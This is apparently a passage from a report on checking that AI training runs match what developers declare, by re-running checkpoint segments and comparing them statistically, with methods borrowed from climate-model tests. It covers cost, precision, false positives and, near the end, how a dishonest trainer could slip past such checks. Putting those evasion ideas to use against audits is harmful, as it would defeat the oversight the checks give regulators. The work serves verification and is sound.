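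A statistical check is already applied to companies that have a reason to cheat. In the MLPerf Training benchmark, hardware companies compete to train a standard model to a set quality in the least time. Results vary so much that MLCommons, the consortium that runs the benchmark, discards the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest. According to its *Benchmark Suite Results*, this still leaves an uncertainty of about 2.5 per cent for image tasks and 5 per cent for others. Companies must submit between 5 and 40 runs, depending on the task, and a compliance checker compares how quickly these converge with how quickly reference runs do, according to Dell Technologies. The checker looks only for submissions that converge faster than the reference, which would gain an unfair advantage, so a submission that trained a somewhat different model at the normal speed could pass.

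### An illustrative design

The following design illustrates how CESM's short test could be adapted to a training segment. Nobody has tried it. Suppose a trainer reports a run of one million steps with a checkpoint every 100 steps, and the verifier wants to check one segment.

1. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of the segment, including the optimizer's state.
2. It re-runs the segment 200 times with the declared code, data order and random seeds. Each time it first changes the weights by about one part in ten million, close to the rounding error of single precision.
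3. From each final checkpoint it calculates 40 numbers. Four are losses on fixed samples of text. The other 36 come from dividing the layers into 12 groups and measuring three norms (overall sizes) in each: the norm of the weights, the norm of their change since the start of the segment, and the norm of the gradient on a fixed batch.
4. It standardizes the 40 numbers and calculates principal components (PCs) from the 200 re-runs, keeping enough to account for 95 per cent of the variance. Suppose that this takes 25.
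5. It calculates the same 40 numbers from the trainer's reported checkpoint and converts them into 25 scores.

The choice of 40 variables follows the atmosphere model MPAS-A, for which an ensemble of 200 runs was enough to test 43 variables. Including a separate norm for every layer of a large model would require a much larger ensemble. The verifier calculates every number from the checkpoints, so the trainer can't influence the result by misreporting its losses.

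Losses and norms may not be the right things to measure. TTrace's developers describe a bug that took 4,000 steps to move the loss by 3 per cent, and the gradient norm looked normal for much of that time. But developers chose thresholds like this, of a few per cent, by habit. If honest re-runs agree on the loss to within 0.01 per cent, an ensemble could reveal a shift far smaller than 3 per cent.

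A more serious weakness of norms is that they discard direction. Training on the wrong data could move the weights as far as training on the right data but in a different direction, and the norms would hardly differ. A global average has the same problem, because it does not change when heat moves between two ocean cells.

A verifier could reduce this problem by adding random projections. It would pick a random direction in the space of all the weights and record how far the weights had moved along it. In a model with d weights, a difference of length D between two runs typically has a length of about

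D / √d

along a random direction. This is tiny, but the differences among honest re-runs shrink by about the same factor, so their ratio survives. When Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on different batches for 1,000 steps, the weights ended up between 5 and 30 times as far apart as they did after small perturbations. A handful of projections should detect a difference of that size. An undeclared change to one or two batches would move the weights much less, and no one has measured whether it would stand out.

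### What the test would cost

The 200 re-runs take 20,000 training steps, or 2 per cent of the million-step run. If the original run cost $100 million and the verifier pays the same for computing, checking one segment costs $2 million. Three re-runs would take 300 steps, or 0.03 per cent, and cost $30,000.

Unlike CESM's developers, a verifier can't reuse one large ensemble for many tests, because each segment starts from a different checkpoint and uses different data. The differences between checkpoints in Liu and colleagues' experiment suggest that an ensemble from one part of training would give badly wrong limits for another. Testing ten segments, each with a new ensemble, would take 20 per cent as much compute as the run itself.

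The verifier could save money by starting with a few re-runs and making the full ensemble only when the reported result looks unusual. If the report is honest and the hardware matches, the reported result is just one more draw from the same distribution. Among 13 re-runs and the reported result, it will be the most unusual of the 14 about 7 per cent of the time. The average cost for an honest segment is then

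0.13% + (1/14) × 2% ≈ 0.27%

of the run. Three re-runs would be cheaper at first, but a quarter of honest segments would need the full ensemble, for an average of 0.53 per cent. The drawback of any such screening is that it lets through a small change that doesn't make the result the most unusual of the group.

The percentages also depend on the length of the run. The one-billion-parameter models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* were trained for 69,369 steps, so 20,000 steps would be 29 per cent of the total. For a run that short, the verifier would need much shorter segments or far fewer re-runs.

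### Segment length

Short segments take less compute to re-run, and honest re-runs stay close together over them. That closeness let the nine-step climate test detect darkened glaciers in the model. But a short segment also contains less data, so the verifier must test more of them to cover the same share of training.

However, the trainer has to save a checkpoint for every possible starting point. With an optimizer that stores two averages for each weight, a single-precision checkpoint takes about 12 bytes per parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters, each checkpoint would take up about 12 terabytes, and 10,000 checkpoints would take up 120 petabytes. Saving one every 1,000 steps would cut the total to 12 petabytes, but an ensemble would then require 20 per cent as much compute as the run instead of 2 per cent.

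Within these limits, the verifier could choose the length at which the number of variables failing a normality test stops falling, as Price-Broncucia and colleagues did for MPAS-A. It might have to repeat this at several stages of training, because 100 steps might be too many at a sensitive checkpoint but leave the re-runs barely separated at an insensitive one.

### Low precision

Much of AI training uses the 16-bit format bf16, in which neighbouring numbers differ by roughly half a per cent. Rounding could therefore erase the perturbations, as it did when MPAS-A ran in single precision. Liu and colleagues advise measuring a perturbation after the software has converted it to the training format.

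Many training programs avoid the problem by keeping a single-precision copy of the weights and rounding it to bf16 for each step. A change of one part in ten million will alter a rounded weight only if the original weight lies very close to a rounding boundary, as about one in 50,000 does. In a model with a billion weights, around 20,000 rounded weights would change, which is more than enough for the test. If the checkpoint contains only low-precision weights, the verifier has to move some of them by a whole unit in the last digit.

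It could also leave the weights unperturbed and rely on the GPU's own variation, which made the one-billion-parameter runs diverge within a step. This approach would be more realistic because the disturbance recurs at every step, whereas a one-time perturbation may not represent a different machine, as CESM's developers discovered with Mira. But the approach produces no spread if the training software is deterministic. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, as deterministic from end to end. A verifier with the same chips and software could then require an exact match.

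Very low precision can make exact matching easier. Numbers in the four-bit format MXFP4 have so few digits that a single-precision sum of their products often needs no rounding, in which case the order of the additions doesn't affect the result. *CertiSum* describes a method that checks whether rounding is needed and uses slower exact arithmetic when it is. The method is still often faster than ordinary training in bf16. If a trainer adopted it, the verifier would not need an ensemble.

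### Which hardware to include

Moving to another machine with the same type of GPU seems to add little variation. In the comparison of one-billion-parameter runs, two runs on different machines were about 7 per cent further apart after 100 steps than two on the same machine. How software divides the work among GPUs may matter more.

The same researchers found this out when they tried to speed up a later stage of training. They ran 50 steps twice with the original settings, and accepted a new setting if its loss never differed from either run by more than 1.25 times the largest difference between those two runs. One way of dividing the stored data among the GPUs failed this test. Its loss was higher than the reference at 44 of 48 steps, by an average of 0.37. That looks like a consistent shift, as with fused multiply-add in climate models. The team did not establish the cause.

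The check itself was unreliable, though. The researchers also ran pairs of training jobs at the same time on the same GPUs, which shouldn't affect the results. Four of the six jobs fell outside the limits, including two that used the same settings as the reference runs. Two reference runs were too few to show whether sharing a GPU had altered the training or the limits were too narrow, but an ensemble of 200 would have been enough.

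A verifier should therefore match the trainer's type of chip, software version and division of work as closely as it can. If it has to include other configurations, a separate ensemble for each would avoid the loss of statistical power that Karvonen and colleagues saw when they used one threshold for two types of GPU.

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers. One program usually generates the answers and another calculates the update, and the two may round differently. A re-run that generated its own answers would soon be training on different data. The verifier would need the answers the trainer saved, and would have to check separately that the model could have produced them.

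### Same behaviour or same run

Climate model developers use an ensemble test to check whether two configurations behave alike. If a port produces the same distribution of weather as the original, they accept that no single run matches. A verifier of AI training, however, has to find out whether particular data and code produced a particular checkpoint, and a model that behaves normally might have come from other data or code.

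A model's behaviour can be a poor guide to its training data. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compared 75 training runs, three on each of 25 collections of text. The researchers gave all the models the same safety training, then measured how often each complied with about 3,200 prompts designed to get around its safeguards. The results had a correlation of 0.81 between models trained separately on the same text and 0.78 between models trained on different text, so replacing the whole data set made little more difference than repeating the run. Someone comparing finished models in this way could easily accept one trained on the wrong data.

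Restarting from a reported checkpoint makes the data much easier to check, because both runs start from the same point and see the same batches in the same order. When Liu and colleagues changed the batch order for their smaller model, the updates ended up about 1.43 apart, as far apart as unrelated updates would be, and the loss differed by about 0.5. Small perturbations never changed the loss by more than 0.06. A test of a segment should therefore detect a complete change of data, even at a sensitive checkpoint.

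Substituted data is harder to detect when it resembles the original. If a trainer replaced a few documents with others on the same subjects, the gradient might hardly change. The difference could then fall within the variation among honest re-runs, and the segment would pass. A pass means only that the test found no difference larger than that variation in the quantities it measured.

Karvonen and colleagues draw the same distinction for answers from a finished model. If a check only requires answers to come from the right distribution, a provider can choose among many acceptable ones, but fixing the random seed removes almost all of that choice. The ensemble for a training run must therefore keep the declared seeds and data order fixed. An ensemble that varied them would show how a typical run behaves, and a test based on it would accept far too many runs.

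### One result instead of three

CESM's rule needs three new runs, but the trainer has only one checkpoint to report for the end of a segment. The verifier can still test that checkpoint by counting the PCs that lie too far from the ensemble mean. If it fails any checkpoint with at least three of 25 PCs more than 2.46 standard deviations from the mean, the false positive rate is about 0.5 per cent.

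It can do better by using the size of each deviation, which CESM's rule ignores:

Q = Σ (sₖ / σₖ)²

where sₖ is the reported result's score on PC k and σₖ is the standard deviation of the re-runs' scores. For an honest result, Q should average 25, and it should exceed 46.9 about 0.5 per cent of the time. The table compares the methods for an invented fault that shifts five of the 25 PCs.

| Shift in each of the five PCs | One result, counting PCs | One result, using Q | Three runs, CESM's rule |
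|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 28% | 40% | 54% |
| 3 standard deviations | 88% | 95% | over 99% |

CESM's rule detects more even though its false positive rate here is only 0.05 per cent, a tenth of the rate for the other two. All these figures assume that the scores are independent and normally distributed and that their spread is known exactly. With only 200 re-runs, honest results would fail more often than the formula predicts, as happens with small climate ensembles. The verifier couldn't check the false positive rate well from a single ensemble, since 0.5 per cent of 200 runs is one run.

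### Testing many segments

A false positive rate of 0.5 per cent is low for a climate developer who tests a few ports a year. Suppose that a regulator checks ten segments from each of 100 training runs, all of them honest. It tests 1,000 segments and should expect about five failures. For each trainer, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%

so about five of the 100 would face a false accusation.

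A stricter limit reduces false accusations but also makes cheating harder to detect. To keep the chance of any false positive among 1,000 segments at 5 per cent, the regulator would have to lower the false positive rate for each segment to 0.005 per cent. In the example above, the probability of detecting a shift of three standard deviations in five PCs would fall from 95 to about 67 per cent. The verifier would also have to use an ensemble of 200 re-runs to estimate a limit that only one honest segment in 20,000 would fail. It could do so only by assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution far into the tails.

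The regulator could instead judge the total number of failures. With 1,000 honest segments, 12 or more failures would occur only about 0.5 per cent of the time, so a total that high would be strong evidence that something was wrong. The total wouldn't show which trainers were responsible, and a single false segment could pass for one of the expected failures.

Following up a failure is harder than in climate modelling. A climate model developer who suspects bad luck can make three new runs. The verifier can also make more re-runs, but the reported checkpoint stays the same, so an honest result that fell far from the re-runs by chance will still look wrong. A failure should therefore lead to an investigation rather than be treated as conclusive. The verifier could test neighbouring segments, since a lasting change to the code or data would probably affect those too. It could also ask the trainer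 to repeat the segment on the original machines under supervision. If the supervised results differ from the verifier's in the same way as the reported one, the hardware is the likely explanation.

### When the trainer wants to pass

The climate tests work on the assumption that nobody is trying to cheat. Even so, Milroy and colleagues constructed changes that the nine-step test missed. A dishonest trainer would have more at stake and much more time to look for such changes.

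The illustrative design checks 25 scores for a model that may have a trillion weights. A huge number of different models would produce acceptable scores, and most of them didn't come from the declared training. A trainer could also exploit honest variation. At the sensitive checkpoint in Liu and colleagues' experiment, a change of 10⁻⁵ altered 36 per cent of the model's most likely tokens within 200 steps, while the loss hardly changed. If ordinary rounding can lead to models that differ this much, a trainer could choose the one it preferred from many that would pass. The false positive rate doesn't measure how easily someone could exploit this, because it describes only honest results.

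One response is for the verifier to choose segments at random after the trainer has published fingerprints of its checkpoints, as in *SciCheck*, and preferably of its data and code too. The trainer then can't prepare a convincing version of a segment after learning which one the verifier will check. In Yao and colleagues' scheme for finished models, a provider who loses a dispute also forfeits a deposit. Choosing segments this way is a strong defence against a trainer who invents whole segments, but a weaker one if the test often misses the fault. If a tenth of the segments were altered and the test had a 40 per cent chance of detecting each one, checking 20 random segments would expose the trainer 56 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for a perfect test.

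Choosing segments at random doesn't help against a small bias in every segment. Each re-run starts from the trainer's own checkpoint, so the comparison starts over every 100 steps, while the bias's effect on the model may build up over 10,000 segments. Yao and colleagues looked for a similar build-up within a single pass through a network and found that small permitted errors did not naturally compound. Nobody has published the equivalent experiment for a long training run.

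The verifier could look for such a bias by combining segments. If one score is half a standard deviation too high in each of 100 segments, no single segment will look suspicious. But the average of 100 scores from an honest run has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so an average of 0.5 is five standard deviations too high. With 13 re-runs per segment, this check would use 13 per cent as much compute as the original run. It works only if the bias consistently shifts the same quantities in the same direction.

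Another reply is to keep the statistics secret, since a trainer can't easily aim for numbers it doesn't know. But to justify an accusation, the verifier would have to reveal what it had measured, and the next trainer would then know. A verifier free to choose its statistics after seeing the result could also keep looking until it found one that failed by chance. Random projections can avoid both problems if everyone knows the procedure in advance and a public random draw picks the directions after the trainer has committed to its checkpoints.

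Secrecy may matter less when a test checks more of the computation. Yao and colleagues tried attacks against their measured limits, and these failed even though the attacker knew the limits. But their test checked the output of every operation in a finished model, which left the attacker far less freedom than a test of 25 scores at the end of a training segment would leave.

The verifier should also control the re-runs. If it uses its own machines and software, the trainer can't directly tamper with the ensemble or widen its spread. But the verifier then needs suitable hardware, as well as the trainer's weights and data, which most companies guard closely. It also still depends on the trainer's description of the original hardware, and a false description could make the ensemble too wide or put it in the wrong place.

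Even a perfect re-run checks only what the trainer declared. If the declared data contains examples that teach the model something harmful, the re-run will teach it the same thing and the segment will pass, so someone has to inspect the data separately. Re-running a declared segment also cannot reveal training that the trainer never reported, such as a second run on other machines or extra steps after the last checkpoint.
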